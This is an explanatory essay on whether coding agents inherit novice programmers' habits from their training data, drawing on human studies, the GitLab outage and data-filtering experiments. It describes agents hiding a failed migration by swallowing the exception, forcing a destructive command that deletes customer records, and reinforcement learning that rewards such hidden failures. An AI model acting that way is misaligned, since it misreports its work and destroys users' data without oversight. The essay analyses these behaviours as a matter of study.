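# How the expertise of the people in training data shapes the judgment of coding agents under pressure

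## Novice habits, expert judgment and how a coding agent is trained

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, writes code and runs commands in a loop to finish a software task. It learns partly from public code, answers on programming forums and recordings of people or other models at work. Beginners wrote a good deal of this material, and experienced people in a hurry wrote some of the rest. When an agent hides an error, or deletes data to get past an obstacle, people may naturally suspect that it picked up the habit from these sources. This assumes both that beginners behave this way more than experts and that training passes the difference on. The evidence for the first assumption, from research on programmers, is more mixed than one might expect.

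### A migration that fails twice

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to finish a database migration for its online shop. A migration is a scripted change to how a database stores its records, and this one adds a rule that no two customers may share an email address. A release is due that afternoon. The agent runs the command and gets an exception, the signal a program raises when an operation fails. It runs the command again and gets the same exception.

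The agent has four options. It can silence the error by wrapping the command in code that catches the exception and ignores it, which programmers call swallowing the exception. The script then finishes without reporting an error, even though the rule is not in place. The agent can force the command with an option that lets the tool discard any data blocking it, in this case customer records. This is a destructive command, meaning that its effect is hard or impossible to undo. The agent can investigate by querying for addresses that occur twice and checking the orders attached to each. Or it can stop and ask the person who set the task.

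A novice would probably choose one of the first two, since both remove the obstacle. An experienced database engineer would more likely infer from the failure that the table contains duplicates, that some code put them there, and that two accounts with the same address may belong to a single customer with two sets of orders. She would run the query, and if the answer depended on what the business wants done with those accounts, she would ask. But she might also force the command without hesitating if she knew that the database was a throwaway copy full of invented customers, so the action alone does not show how skilled the person is.

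A novice habit is a practice more common among beginners than among experts. The usual example is silencing an error without finding its cause. Researchers can test whether a practice qualifies by comparing how often each group does it.

### What novices and experts do with errors

The most direct evidence comes from interviews by Shah, Görg and Harrold (2010) with eight novice developers in industry, who averaged two years of experience, and seven experts, who had at least five. The novices tended to neglect exceptions until the programming language forced them to write some handling code or a system failure forced them to address the subject. Most of them used exceptions only as a debugging aid. The experts considered exception handling a crucial part of development, and they also recognized the novices' approach and could suggest reasons for it. The sample is small, and developers' descriptions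 of their work may differ from the code they write.

*Students' Strategies for Exception Handling* (Rashkovits and Lavy, 2011) reports firmer counts from a classroom study in which 56 college students were given a written problem centered on exceptions. Twenty-three used no exception mechanism, 25 used it poorly, and seven reached the top two levels of the grading scale (the published counts leave one student out). A low score didn't always mean that a student had neglected the error, because the scale rewarded a well-designed hierarchy of exception types and the bottom level included students who used the old-fashioned approach of handling the error on the spot or returning an error code. The students' own explanations are perhaps more useful than the counts. They said they had practiced too little, had seen too few examples, and had concentrated on producing a solution that worked. The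 first two are gaps in knowledge, but the third is a response to what they thought the exercise rewarded.

The usual reference for the contrast between causes and symptoms is a 2007 laboratory study, *Program Comprehension as Fact Finding*. LaToza, Garlan and colleagues watched thirteen developers spend three hours improving the design of an open-source text editor of about 54,000 lines. In one task, a routine that updates the status bar ran six or seven times whenever the user switched files. All three "experts" dealt with the cause by adding a switch that held back the updates until the change of file was complete. Of the ten "novices", four deleted individual calls that they believed to be redundant, one built a class to log the events, and five changed nothing. In the other task, a method whose name suggested that it only looked up a value also changed that value. One novice responded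 by renaming the method. The experts chose better places to read, though they read no more of the code than the novices did. They also recognized familiar patterns, such as a cache, where novices worked through the code line by line.

The study is only suggestive. Its "novices" were not beginners, but mostly graduate students with up to three years in industry. The researchers classed one of the three experts as an expert partly because he had produced the same solution as the other two, which is circular. On the second task, he made the same surface repair as six of the novices. The researchers also chose their points of comparison after looking at the data.

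Larger samples give a different result. Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering*, analyzed records from 1,356 developers, mostly from industry, who had each completed the same ten exercises in a training course between 1995 and 2006. They counted anyone with at least three years of experience as an expert. The median defect figure was 6 for experts and 5 for novices, and experts wrote a median of 6 lines an hour against 5 for novices. Neither difference was statistically reliable, so years of experience predicted almost nothing about defects. The finding is limited by the exercises, which each took about an afternoon and 100 to 200 lines. Most were statistical routines with the formulas supplied, and none involved somebody else's code or a live database, so they didn't test the other skills needed when a migration fails for an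 unknown reason.

*How Developers Use Exception Handling in Java?*, by Asaduzzaman, Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues, is the most relevant work on silenced errors. The researchers searched 274,000 Java projects on GitHub for five bad practices, including empty handlers that swallow an exception and catch-all handlers that treat every failure alike. Developers at all five levels of experience used these practices, and those at the top level used most of the five more than any other group did. If that holds generally, swallowing exceptions in public code does not meet the definition of a novice habit. But the researchers measured experience by the number of changes a developer had committed, and a prolific committer may be careless, or may write many quick personal projects where an empty handler does no harm.

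These results are all affected by the difficulty of measuring expertise. *Towards a Theory of Software Development Expertise* (Baltes and Diehl, 2018) surveyed 335 developers and concluded that experience is not necessarily related to expertise, and that developers' ratings of their own expertise depend on context. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (Feitelson, 2015), a review of experiments that compare students with professionals, argued that these labels are merely proxies for ability, and that abilities in the two groups overlap widely. Real differences in knowledge do exist, however. In one experiment that Feitelson describes, 3 of 30 novices properly understood recursion, in which a procedure calls itself, compared with 8 of 9 more experienced programmers.

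The word "expert" can imply expertise, seniority or care. Expertise is the ability to find out why the migration fails. Seniority is time served or volume of code produced. Care is the willingness to use one's expertise on a Friday afternoon, even when an empty exception handler would also get the release out. The interviews and the laboratory study mainly concern expertise, the training-course records and the GitHub counts mainly concern seniority, and hardly any of this work measures care directly. Code written by senior people might therefore contain many swallowed exceptions, and selecting training data by its authors' years of activity might not reduce the habit.

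### Deadlines, danger and judgment

Some habits that look like inexperience come from haste. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers, many of which define time pressure as the belief that a job needs more time than is available. Most of the better studies found that people under time pressure get more done but do it less well. Checking is among the first things they drop. In one interview study, developers on a tight schedule worked harder but began to skip code reviews, tests and documentation. In a survey of 226 people, respondents named time pressure more often than any other obstacle to reviewing code. Psychologists describe a "tunneling" effect, in which people focus on the urgent goal and neglect longer-term ones, and a quick fix that causes problems next month fits that description well.

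The findings on time pressure are mixed. One company's rushed projects had no more defects than its others, and in one experiment testers under time pressure found more defects per hour, though perhaps fewer overall. Two other experiments in the review suggest that time pressure doesn't always make programmers reckless. People under time pressure were more willing to report bad news in one and to postpone a decision in the other. Both tendencies would favor asking in the migration case.

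It is less clear whether expertise protects people from these effects. Kuutila and colleagues report that professional accountants improved under time pressure while accounting students got worse. An earlier survey of several professions, *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017), lists the idea that experienced workers suffer less as a hypothesis still to be tested on software developers. Field observation gives some reason to doubt it. In *Bumps in the Code* (2021), Lopez, Sharp and colleagues observed or interviewed thirteen software professionals, most with at least ten years of experience, to study how they dealt with errors in everyday work. They handled familiar errors with rules of thumb, such as restarting the program. Unfamiliar errors sometimes left them lost and unsure which of their earlier changes had taken effect, and in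 that state novices and experts behaved in similar, ineffective ways. One developer relied on temporary fixes for a recurring error for over a year, partly to give himself time to understand what his client needed.

The closest human counterpart to the migration case is in *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) by GitLab, a company that hosts software projects. Late in the evening, its engineers were trying to restore the standby copy of their main database, but the copying tool hung without producing any useful output. It kept hanging after they retried several times, changed settings and restarted the database. One engineer guessed that files left over from earlier attempts were in the way and tried to delete the database directory on the standby machine, but was logged in to the main machine. The engineer noticed within a second or two, but about 300 gigabytes had already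 been deleted. The regular backups did not exist because the backup job had been failing, and the mail server had rejected its warnings. GitLab estimated that it lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 user accounts.

The copying tool had been working correctly. It waits silently until the main database starts to send data, which another engineer knew but neither GitLab's internal guides nor the official manual made clear. As one remedy, GitLab planned to change the command prompt on every machine so that staff could more easily see which one they were on. The company chose this over blocking dangerous commands because it reasoned that people will make mistakes anyway and need to be able to recover quickly.

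The incident shows why judgment should be defined independently of outcomes. Judgment is the choice of whether to act, check, ask or stop, assessed on what the person or agent could know at the time. Not knowing about the silent wait was therefore not a failure of judgment. Deleting a directory on a guess, late at night and without first confirming the machine's name, was arguably a failure of judgment, and would have been one even if the session had been on the right machine. The same applies to an agent that forces the migration and happens to hit a test copy.

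Pressure here means any feature of the situation that makes a shortcut tempting, such as a deadline in the instructions, repeated failure or a blocked path. The definition is broader than a shortage of time because a language model doesn't lose personal time when a task runs long. The GitLab engineers faced at least repeated failure and a blocked path.

Pressure is easy to confuse with plain danger, and chess gives an idea of how much danger can matter. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, took some 25 million decisions from real games with at most six pieces left on the board. Computers have solved all such positions, so every move is either sound or a blunder. For each position the researchers computed the "blunder potential" β, the share of legal moves that are blunders. They then fitted a simple model in which a player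 is c times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder, which makes the expected blunder rate

β / (c − (c − 1)β).

The formula fit online amateurs best with c ≈ 15 and tournament games between top players best with c ≈ 100. When half the available moves are bad, it predicts an error rate of about 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the top players. When nine in ten are bad, it predicts about 38% and 8%. A top player in a dangerous position therefore errs more often than an amateur in a moderate one. In the amateur games, a 0.2 increase in blunder potential raised the error rate more than a 600-point drop in rating did. With a 600-point advantage, the stronger player should score about 97% of the points. Time remaining had less effect than blunder potential or rating, as long as the player had more than about ten seconds left.

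The proportions from chess will not carry over to databases, because chess players see the whole board and cannot ask anyone for help. The warning still applies, though, because observers tend to credit or blame the person for what the situation produced, and anyone who compares two coding agents on tasks of unequal danger could make the same mistake.

### The stages that shape an agent

An agent can pick up a habit at several points in its training, and its finished behavior does not show which. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a very large body of text and code. At each position the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and training adjusts the model to reduce the sum of −log *p* over the whole corpus. This sum has no term for the author's skill, so a line by a careful database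 engineer counts the same as a line of equal length by someone in their first week. The mix of authors depends on how the corpus was collected. If people in the corpus often responded to a failed migration by writing the option that forces it through, the model learns to predict that option after a failed migration.

The second stage, supervised fine-tuning, usually uses the same arithmetic as the first but trains on a far smaller set of demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a person or model doing a task the way the developer wants. If a demonstration shows an engineer responding to the duplicate-address error by querying the table first, the model becomes more likely to do the same in similar situations. At this stage, the developer does choose who produces the examples, at least in principle.

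In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks. Each attempt produces a trajectory, which is the full sequence of observations, reasoning, commands and results. A check then scores the trajectory, and for coding tasks this check is often a set of automatic tests. Training makes the steps in high-scoring trajectories more probable and the steps in low-scoring ones less so, so it can only favor good work that the check can detect. If the check only looks at whether the migration script finishes without an error, a swallowed exception scores as well as a real repair and takes fewer steps. The students who concentrated on a working solution were in much the same position.

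These stages interact. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviors the model already tries occasionally, and most of those come from pretraining. A habit might thus be rare after pretraining, survive fine-tuning because no demonstration addressed it, and become common once reinforcement learning rewards it. It may then be wrong to attribute the habit to the data or the reward alone, although there is still an answer to which one a developer should change.

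At run time the model's parameters are normally fixed, and its behavior then depends on the prompt and tools. The prompt includes the user's instructions, the files the agent has opened and the output of earlier commands. The tools determine whether the agent can query the database, use the forcing option or ask a person. One line of output identifying the database as the live one can change which action is sensible, and may change which action the model takes, without further training.

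### The hypothesis and its two main rivals

Loosely, the hypothesis is that agents behave like novices because novices wrote their training data. A test would compare two models that differ only in the expertise of the people who wrote their data. Both models would have the same design, the same amount of data on the same subjects, and the same fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, prompts and tools. Researchers would place both in situations like the failed migration, with and without pressure, and count how often each silences the error, forces the command, investigates or asks. If the hypothesis is right, the model trained on novices' work will silence errors and force commands more often when the facts available to it are reason to check first. In a stronger version of the hypothesis, the gap also widens as pressure rises.

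Expertise is hard to measure. Nobody can examine millions of anonymous authors, so a researcher must use an expertise proxy, a measurable stand-in such as votes, reputation or review history. Years of experience and number of commits are easy to obtain, but in the human studies they did little to predict defects or swallowed exceptions. An experiment that sorted authors by either might therefore find no effect even if the hypothesis were true.

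A rival explanation is that reward training causes the habit. On this account, the model silences the error because silencing scored well, and it would have learned to do so whoever wrote the corpus, as long as the move turned up occasionally. The habit should then grow during reinforcement learning while the pretraining data stays the same, and shrink when the check starts to penalize hidden failures. The author-expertise hypothesis instead predicts that the two models already differ before reward training starts.

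The other rival explanation is that the agent merely lacks facts about its situation. It doesn't know that the database is live, that no backup exists, or that someone is available to answer a question, so it does what would be reasonable on a test copy. GitLab's engineer was partly in this position, because the manual was missing a paragraph and skill could not have supplied what it left out. If this explanation is right, giving the agent the facts should change its behavior without retraining. If an agent reads that the customer table is live, that there is no backup and that the forcing option deletes rows, and still forces the migration, that is evidence against this explanation but not against the author-expertise or reward explanations.

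## Who wrote the training data, and what happens when poor code is removed

To compare two models that differ only in the expertise of the people who wrote their data, a researcher must first know who those people were. This requires data provenance, the record of where training data came from, who wrote it and under what conditions. The builders of open corpora document where the data came from fairly well, but hardly document who wrote it or under what conditions. Most researchers have therefore studied the code instead of its authors. They find flawed code with an automatic tool, remove it, and train a model on the rest. The results are informative, but using them to draw conclusions about inexperienced authors requires a further inference that is weaker than it looks.

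### What goes into a corpus

DeepSeek-Coder, a family of open code models, has one of the better-documented training mixtures. *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) reports that its pretraining corpus contained 2 trillion tokens, of which 87% were code in 87 programming languages, 10% were English text from GitHub's Markdown files and StackExchange, and 3% were Chinese articles. Programmers usually write project descriptions in Markdown, and StackExchange is the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. Forum posts therefore made up less than a tenth of the corpus, although some of the source files surely contain snippets copied from a forum.

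A newer open corpus, Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, covers 224 million GitHub repositories (project folders) in 770 languages. According to Hugging Face, the subset prepared for training has about 4.9 trillion tokens from 173 million repositories and reflects the state of GitHub in August 2025. The corresponding subset of the 2024 version had about 550 billion tokens. A collection this large almost certainly mixes course exercises and abandoned experiments with production systems, and *Fresh Data for Coding Models* warns that it may also include malicious code.

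For each repository, Hugging Face lists the number of commits, stars, forks, issues and pull requests, and whether an organization owns it. None of these fields measures an author's skill. The crawl also took only the latest state of each project's main branch. In the migration example, such a snapshot would include the script the team settled on. It would leave out the two failures, the query that found the duplicate addresses and the question to the shop's owner, even though most of the engineer's judgment went into those steps.

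Some other sources do preserve steps. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) added GitHub pull requests, documentation, and notebooks from the data-analysis site Kaggle to its source files. A pull request is a proposed change that other people can discuss before it enters the project. *OctoLong* (2026) uses about 2.3 million samples of issue reports and pull-request discussions, nearly a third of the samples in its group of repository and code-adjacent data. A model can learn from these discussions that a colleague objected to an empty exception handler, which the finished file would not show.

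Nearly all of this material is public, which skews it. *CIDR* (2026) points out that the established code datasets it surveys draw only on public open-source repositories. Companies keep most of their internal code private, along with their records of failed releases and repaired databases. The training data therefore probably underrepresents the work engineers do to look after live customer data, which is the kind of work relevant to destructive commands.

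Models write a growing part of the training data. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pretraining corpus of about 10.6 trillion tokens that includes public source files, web pages containing code, and synthetic code reviews, rewrites and explanations. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes five kinds of text that models generated from real repository code, including critiques of the code and dialogues in which a teacher explains it to a student. If a beginner wrote the original file and a model wrote the critique, the beginner's mistake may enter the corpus with a correction attached, or with praise if the model missed it.

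*Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) goes further by inventing a development history for a finished repository. A language model simulates how a team of agents might have planned and written the code, and the researchers then replace unreliable parts of the simulation with facts from the repository. This supplies the steps that a snapshot lacks, but a history worked out backward from a successful result is unlikely to include the wrong guesses, the repeated error or the moment when someone should have stopped.

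### Who supplies the records of agents at work

Records of people working with agents are the newest source of training data, and *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the best public view of who provides them. It contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories, with about 229,000 user prompts and 2 million agent actions, such as reading a file or running a command. The developers installed a tool that logs their sessions and chose to publish the logs. They are early adopters, and about 69% of the data comes from one agent, Claude Code.

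A language model sorted the sessions by the user's behavior. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and corrects the agent's work in detail. The label describes how someone works, so a beginner could also receive it. Claude Code users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Training only on the agent's turns would give a model few examples of asking for clarification. It would also leave out the users' complaints, which would contain much of the human expertise.

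Older open datasets contain even less human input. Baumann and colleagues compare their dataset with ten others. Eight of these include full agent trajectories, but none of the ten includes human prompts. People wrote the tasks and surrounding code in many of them, but models made most of the recorded choices about what to do next.

Session logs may also enter pretraining data by accident. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines part of SWE-chat with 14,789 sessions found by searching GitHub for Markdown files in which another tool saves chat histories. These files are in ordinary repositories, so anyone who collects Markdown from GitHub for training could collect them too.

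Outsiders know much less about the training data of commercial models. Improta and colleagues note that the training sets of commercial code generators are usually unavailable, and He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Generation and Training*, say that undisclosed data origins make it harder to trace an output to its sources. Outsiders generally cannot tell what share of a commercial agent's data came from forums, how its developer filtered the repositories, or whether customers' sessions were included. They also know little about how skilled the people were who wrote or checked its demonstrations.

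### Questions, answers and votes

A forum page usually has at least two authors. The person who asks often pastes code that fails, and the person who answers explains the failure and posts a replacement. A model trained to predict the whole page in order learns from the broken code, then the description of what went wrong, then the repair. It would learn something different from the same broken code in a repository, where nothing marks it as broken. A corpus builder who extracts only the code blocks from a forum page removes the explanation that identifies which code is broken.

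Removing novices' questions from the training data would still leave bad habits in the answers. In *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?* (2018), Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues identified normal usage patterns for Java programming interfaces in 380,000 GitHub projects, then checked 217,818 Stack Overflow posts against them. About 31% of the posts contained a possible misuse, such as a missing check, that could crash a program or waste resources. Accepted and upvoted answers were not necessarily more reliable than the others.

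The pattern is worse for security. Chen, Fischer and colleagues labeled 1,429 security-related Stack Overflow answers for *How Reliable Is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019) and judged 644 insecure. The insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones, and roughly twice as many views. Age may explain part of the gap, because older answers have had more time to collect votes and may recommend methods that researchers later broke. Still, selecting training data by votes would not have favored the safer answers in this sample.

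The way people vote is a plausible explanation. Many voters arrive with an error message and leave once it is gone. An answer that tells a program to accept every security certificate will make a certificate error disappear at once, and the person who votes for it may never learn that it made the program less secure. Such a vote shows only that the error went away, much like the test in the migration example that checks whether the script finishes without an error and nothing else.

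Reputation, the total points a Stack Overflow user has earned, seems to be a somewhat better proxy for expertise. *A Study of C/C++ Code Weaknesses on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that users who had a higher reputation or had revised more snippets contributed less code with known weaknesses. But in the security sample of Chen and colleagues, 34% of the posts by highly reputable "trusted" users were insecure. Reputation combines points from all subjects, so a user with a high reputation may still be a beginner in the subject of a given post.

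### Stars, reviews and educational value

Source files have no votes, so corpus builders use signals from the repository around them. A GitHub star is a public bookmark that any user can give to a project. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes a code corpus whose builders required at least 10 stars as a first filter for the repositories they crawled themselves. The threshold is easy to apply and removes many throwaway projects. It also removes careful work that few people noticed, and it admits everything in a popular project, including a beginner's first contribution.

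Stars can decide which version of a file stays in the training data. Hugging Face grouped near-duplicate files in The Stack v3 by Jaccard similarity, the number of fragments two files share divided by the number of distinct fragments in both together. Pairs with a similarity of at least 0.7 went into the same group. For the training subset, the company kept one file from each group, using the number of stars as the first criterion. If a popular project contains a swallowed exception, someone may fix it in a less popular copy by changing only a few lines. Both versions may then land in the same group, and the popular, flawed one would be kept. How often this happens is unknown.

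A review history might be the closest thing to a record of how much care went into the code, because it shows that a second person had the chance to object, but it doesn't show how closely that person looked. In research on time pressure by Kuutila and colleagues, developers on tight schedules skipped reviews, so an approval given on release day may mean little. A snapshot of the final files also doesn't show who reviewed which lines.

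Another approach is to grade the text itself, regardless of who wrote it. Microsoft's phi-1, a small code model from 2023, made this popular. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate about 100,000 Python samples by their educational value for a student learning basic coding. They then trained a classifier that needed much less compute to predict those ratings, and applied it to the rest of their Python data from The Stack and Stack Overflow. They tested a 350-million-parameter version of the model on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises with automatic tests. It solved about 12% of the problems after training on the unfiltered data, and almost 18% after fewer training steps on the filtered data.

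That was good evidence for filtering, but the filter selected code that was clear to a learner. Textbook code tends to be short and self-contained, and teachers often leave out error handling so that students can see the main idea. An experienced engineer's long recovery script, full of special cases from past failures, could easily score badly on such a filter. HumanEval would not reveal the loss of this kind of code, since none of its exercises involves a live database or a command that fails for an unknown reason.

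### Tracing an output to its sources

Data attribution tries to trace a particular output back to the training examples behind it. Researchers usually define an example's influence as how much the output's probability would have changed if the example had been missing from training. They could measure this exactly by removing the example and retraining the model, but they would have to repeat that for every example in the corpus.

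Influence functions give an approximation without retraining. For a training example *z* and an output *y*, the influence of *z* on the log-probability of *y* is roughly proportional to

∇log p(y)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇log p(z).

The last term is the direction in which training on *z* moves the model's parameters. The first term is the direction that would make *y* more likely. If the two directions agree, *z* supported the output. The middle term, the inverse of a matrix H, corrects for how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data rises when the parameters move in each direction.

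Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied a version of this method to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They found that the influence on a typical output was spread over many training sequences instead of a handful, which makes common habits hard to study. If a corpus has a hundred thousand empty exception handlers, removing any one of them will change almost nothing, although together they may explain the model's behavior. The calculation also requires the model's parameters and training data, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial agents. It works less well for models trained in several successive stages, because the mathematics is based on small changes around a finished model.

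Methods that need less computation look for traces of the training data in a model's behavior. He and colleagues give an example in which a model writes Python code that uses `urllib2`, a module that doesn't exist in Python 3. Old code in the training data uses the module, which suggests, though only in general terms, where the habit came from. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) uses 16,899 one-line bugs from open-source Java projects, each paired with its fix. It estimates which version The Stack v2 contained, so that researchers can relate a model's exposure to its preference for the bug or the fix.

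Even if a model's output could be traced perfectly to its training data, the trace would only identify a file, not how skilled its author was. An obsolete module suggests that the file is old, and a bug suggests that someone made a mistake, but neither shows whether the author was a student or a principal engineer. The corpus metadata rarely includes that information.

### Removing flawed functions

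Since single examples matter so little, the practical alternative is to remove a whole class of examples and train again. Improta and colleagues did this using about 24 million Python files from The Stack. They extracted the functions that came with a written description, which left about 5.5 million function-description pairs after cleaning. They used 4.4 million of these for training and 551,641 for the final test.

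They searched for flaws with Semgrep, a static analyzer, which inspects code for suspicious patterns without running it. Of the 686 rules they used, 582 concerned security. They counted a function as flawed if it matched at least one rule, as 219,723 functions did (4.98% of the training set). Another 0.84% had syntax errors, so Python could not read them. More than half of the flaws were breaches of good practice, such as opening a file without stating its text encoding or making a network request without a time limit. About a fifth of the flawed functions had security problems. A rarer flaw, closer to the migration case, was starting another program without checking whether it had succeeded.

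The 4.98% figure depends heavily on the analyzer and the sample. An earlier study that Improta and colleagues discuss reported flaws in 39% to 97% of functions in three smaller datasets, but it used a different tool that also flagged indentation and long lines. Requiring a written description probably removed much careless code too, which would make the people who wrote the remaining code look better than average.

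The researchers then fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder twice, once on the full training set and once on the set without the flawed and unreadable functions. Both models wrote a function for each of the same 551,641 test descriptions.

| | Original model | Fine-tuned on all functions | Fine-tuned on cleaned functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with at least one flaw | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
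| Functions with syntax errors | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| Total number of flaws | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| HumanEval problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

The share of flawed functions fell by more than half, and the model's ability to write working code stayed about the same. In one example, the description asked for a hash, a short fingerprint computed from data. The model fine-tuned on all the data used MD5, which is no longer safe for security purposes, while the model fine-tuned on the cleaned data used the stronger SHA-256. Because the two models differed only in their fine-tuning data, this is good evidence that the flawed functions in that data caused more flawed output.

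Improta and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 6.37, which is easy to misread. They compared the models in pairs, one test description at a time, and such a comparison ignores every description on which both models did well or both did badly. It uses only two counts:

odds ratio = (only the full-data model wrote a flaw) / (only the cleaned-data model wrote a flaw) = 6.37.

Together with the percentages in the table, this implies that the full-data model alone wrote a flaw for about 4.4% of the descriptions, the cleaned-data model alone for about 0.7%, and both for about 1.5%. When only one model wrote a flaw, it was more than six times as likely to be the full-data model. But the full-data model's overall odds of writing a flawed function were only about 2.8 times those of the cleaned-data model. The researchers describe the result as six times higher odds of getting a low-quality function,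 which overstates the difference in everyday use.

A bigger limitation is that the study used Semgrep both to select functions for removal and to evaluate the results. The cleaned-data model was therefore trained without the very patterns that the test later penalized. Flaws that matched no Semgrep rule stayed in the training data and went uncounted in the output, so nobody knows whether or how their frequency changed. The researchers checked 400 of Semgrep's reports by hand and confirmed 97.75% of them, which shows that false alarms were rare, but this check could not measure how many flaws Semgrep missed.

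Scores on HumanEval, the main independent measure here, did not improve. With only 164 problems, the benchmark could easily have missed a difference of a few points, but the result gives no sign that removing flawed code made the model more careful in general. The types of flaw with the most serious consequences also fell least. Going by the published shares, security flaws fell by about 45% and correctness flaws by about 32%, compared with about 75% for good-practice flaws and about 71% for maintenance flaws.

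Some of the model's flaws were rare in its training data. Maintenance problems made up 65% of the flaws in the full-data model's output, but only about 20% of the flawed training functions had them. Much of the increase came from two mistakes that Improta and colleagues say people rarely make: leaving out the parentheses in a function call and writing an `if` statement whose two branches do the same thing. Some errors that look like a novice's carelessness may therefore originate with the model, and choosing different human authors would not directly remove them.

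The experiment also changed only the fine-tuning data. Both versions kept what DeepSeek-Coder had learned in pretraining, which may account for some of the 2.16% that remained after the cleaning. In each task, the model wrote a single function from a short description, with no commands to run, no repeated failure and nobody to ask.

### How far the wider evidence reaches

A review by He and colleagues covers 114 papers on the quality of training data and of generated code. It groups the reported links between the two into 12 families. One family covers incorrect or obsolete training code that reappears as incorrect output, another covers vulnerabilities, and another covers subjects with too little training data. The review lists 101 individual links from 67 papers, and 61 of those links concern whether the output is correct.

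Several of the underlying experiments are consistent with the result from Improta and colleagues. In one controlled pretraining experiment, researchers kept the model's design and the amount of data constant and got more correct code after removing samples that failed to compile. In another study, a hand-checked set of security repairs led to better results than an unchecked set about 19 times as large. But filtering doesn't always help. One group found that removing long files improved scores on short tasks when training was limited, but it made the model worse at handling long files, and the advantage disappeared with more training.

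Robustness, the ability of a program to cope with bad input and failed operations, is the family closest to error handling, and only two of the papers address it. In the first, annotators judged generated code at least as robust as the human-written reference in 94.2% of cases, and the researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training data to check inputs. This finding does not fit well with the idea that models inherit a beginner's neglect of errors. In the second, researchers removed empty exception handlers as one step in a broader cleaning, so the results do not show the effect of that step alone.

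The review classifies problems in training data under 13 headings, including security, duplication and lack of variety, but the programmer's level of experience is not one of them. Researchers have a fair amount of evidence on flaws in training code but very little on who wrote it.

### Models trained on students' work

Researchers who use code from a programming course don't have to guess who wrote it, because course records identify the students. In *ParaStudent*, Niousha, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) used homework from an introductory course at the University of California, Berkeley. An automatic grader tested each submission, and students could resubmit without limit or penalty. The researchers fine-tuned two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on 6,911 submissions by 445 students. Each model learned to predict a student's next attempt from the problem and up to ten earlier attempts.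 Some versions also used feedback from an AI tutor as input.

The evaluation used students from a different semester and included some problems that were new to the models. Niousha and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to compare the fraction of tests that real and simulated submissions passed. It measures how far one set of scores must shift on average to match the other. On new problems without tutor feedback, one fine-tuned model was 0.026 away from the real students on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5, which received only a prompt, was 0.565 away because it passed far more tests than the students did. The fine-tuned models also reproduced the students' violations of Python's style guide, and like the students, they began with low scores that rose sharply at the last attempt.

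Fine-tuning on beginners' work produced a model that fails and formats its code the way beginners do, even on problems it had not seen. This is more direct evidence about novice authorship than any experiment that filters code by its flaws. The model matched beginners better as a group than as individuals, since its score for a particular attempt was still off by about 0.30 on average.

But the experiment doesn't show how the model would respond to a professional who asked for a sound migration script, because the researchers wanted it to imitate students and each prompt contained the student's own earlier mistakes. There was also no matching model trained on experts' attempts at the same problems, so we can't separate the effect of inexperience from the effect of training on unfinished attempts, which experts also produce.

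By contrast, a second study with students shows that training on novices' work can improve a model at some tasks. In *Humanizing Automated Programming Feedback*, Pădurean, Liut and colleagues (2025) asked students to act as tutors and write comments on programs with bugs. They collected about 1,900 comments, some of them wrong, and fine-tuned versions of the open models Llama 3 and Phi-3 on them. The fine-tuned models gave more accurate feedback than models that had only received instructions. Comments from experts might have improved the models more, but the researchers did not test this.

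### From flawed code back to its author

It is tempting to treat flawed code as a sign of a novice author, and then to read experiments like that of Improta and colleagues as support for the author-expertise hypothesis. How safe this inference is depends on two things, the share of code that novices write and the difference between the two groups' rates of error. If novices write a fraction *n* of a corpus, and novices and experts write flawed functions at rates *f*ₙ and *f*ₑ, then the chance that a flawed function came from a novice is

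n·fₙ / (n·fₙ + (1 − n)·fₑ).

Suppose that novices write 30% of the functions, and that 8% of their functions have flaws, compared with 4% of experts' functions. These numbers are invented. By the formula, novices would account for 46% of the flawed functions and experts for the other 54%. Removing all the novices' code from the corpus would lower the share of flawed functions from 5.2% to 4%, but it would also discard the 92% of novices' functions that had no flaw.

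The real difference may be smaller than in this example, at least for some flaws. Neither the training-course records of Shrikanth and colleagues nor the GitHub counts of Asaduzzaman and colleagues showed experienced developers doing clearly better. One possible reason is that experts also write code in a hurry. An expert who needs a script for a single afternoon may knowingly swallow an exception. The resulting line looks the same as a beginner's, and the metadata of The Stack v3 doesn't record deadlines.

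One person's expertise also varies by task. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) used a language model to rate users in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from novice to expert, based on how they handled the task at hand. By this standard, a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner at Rust, while an accountant who has never used Python can be an expert on what an accounting script must do. The paper rated users rather than people who wrote training data, but its approach also shows the problem with giving each person in a corpus one fixed skill rating, since an excellent web developer is still a novice when writing their first database migration.

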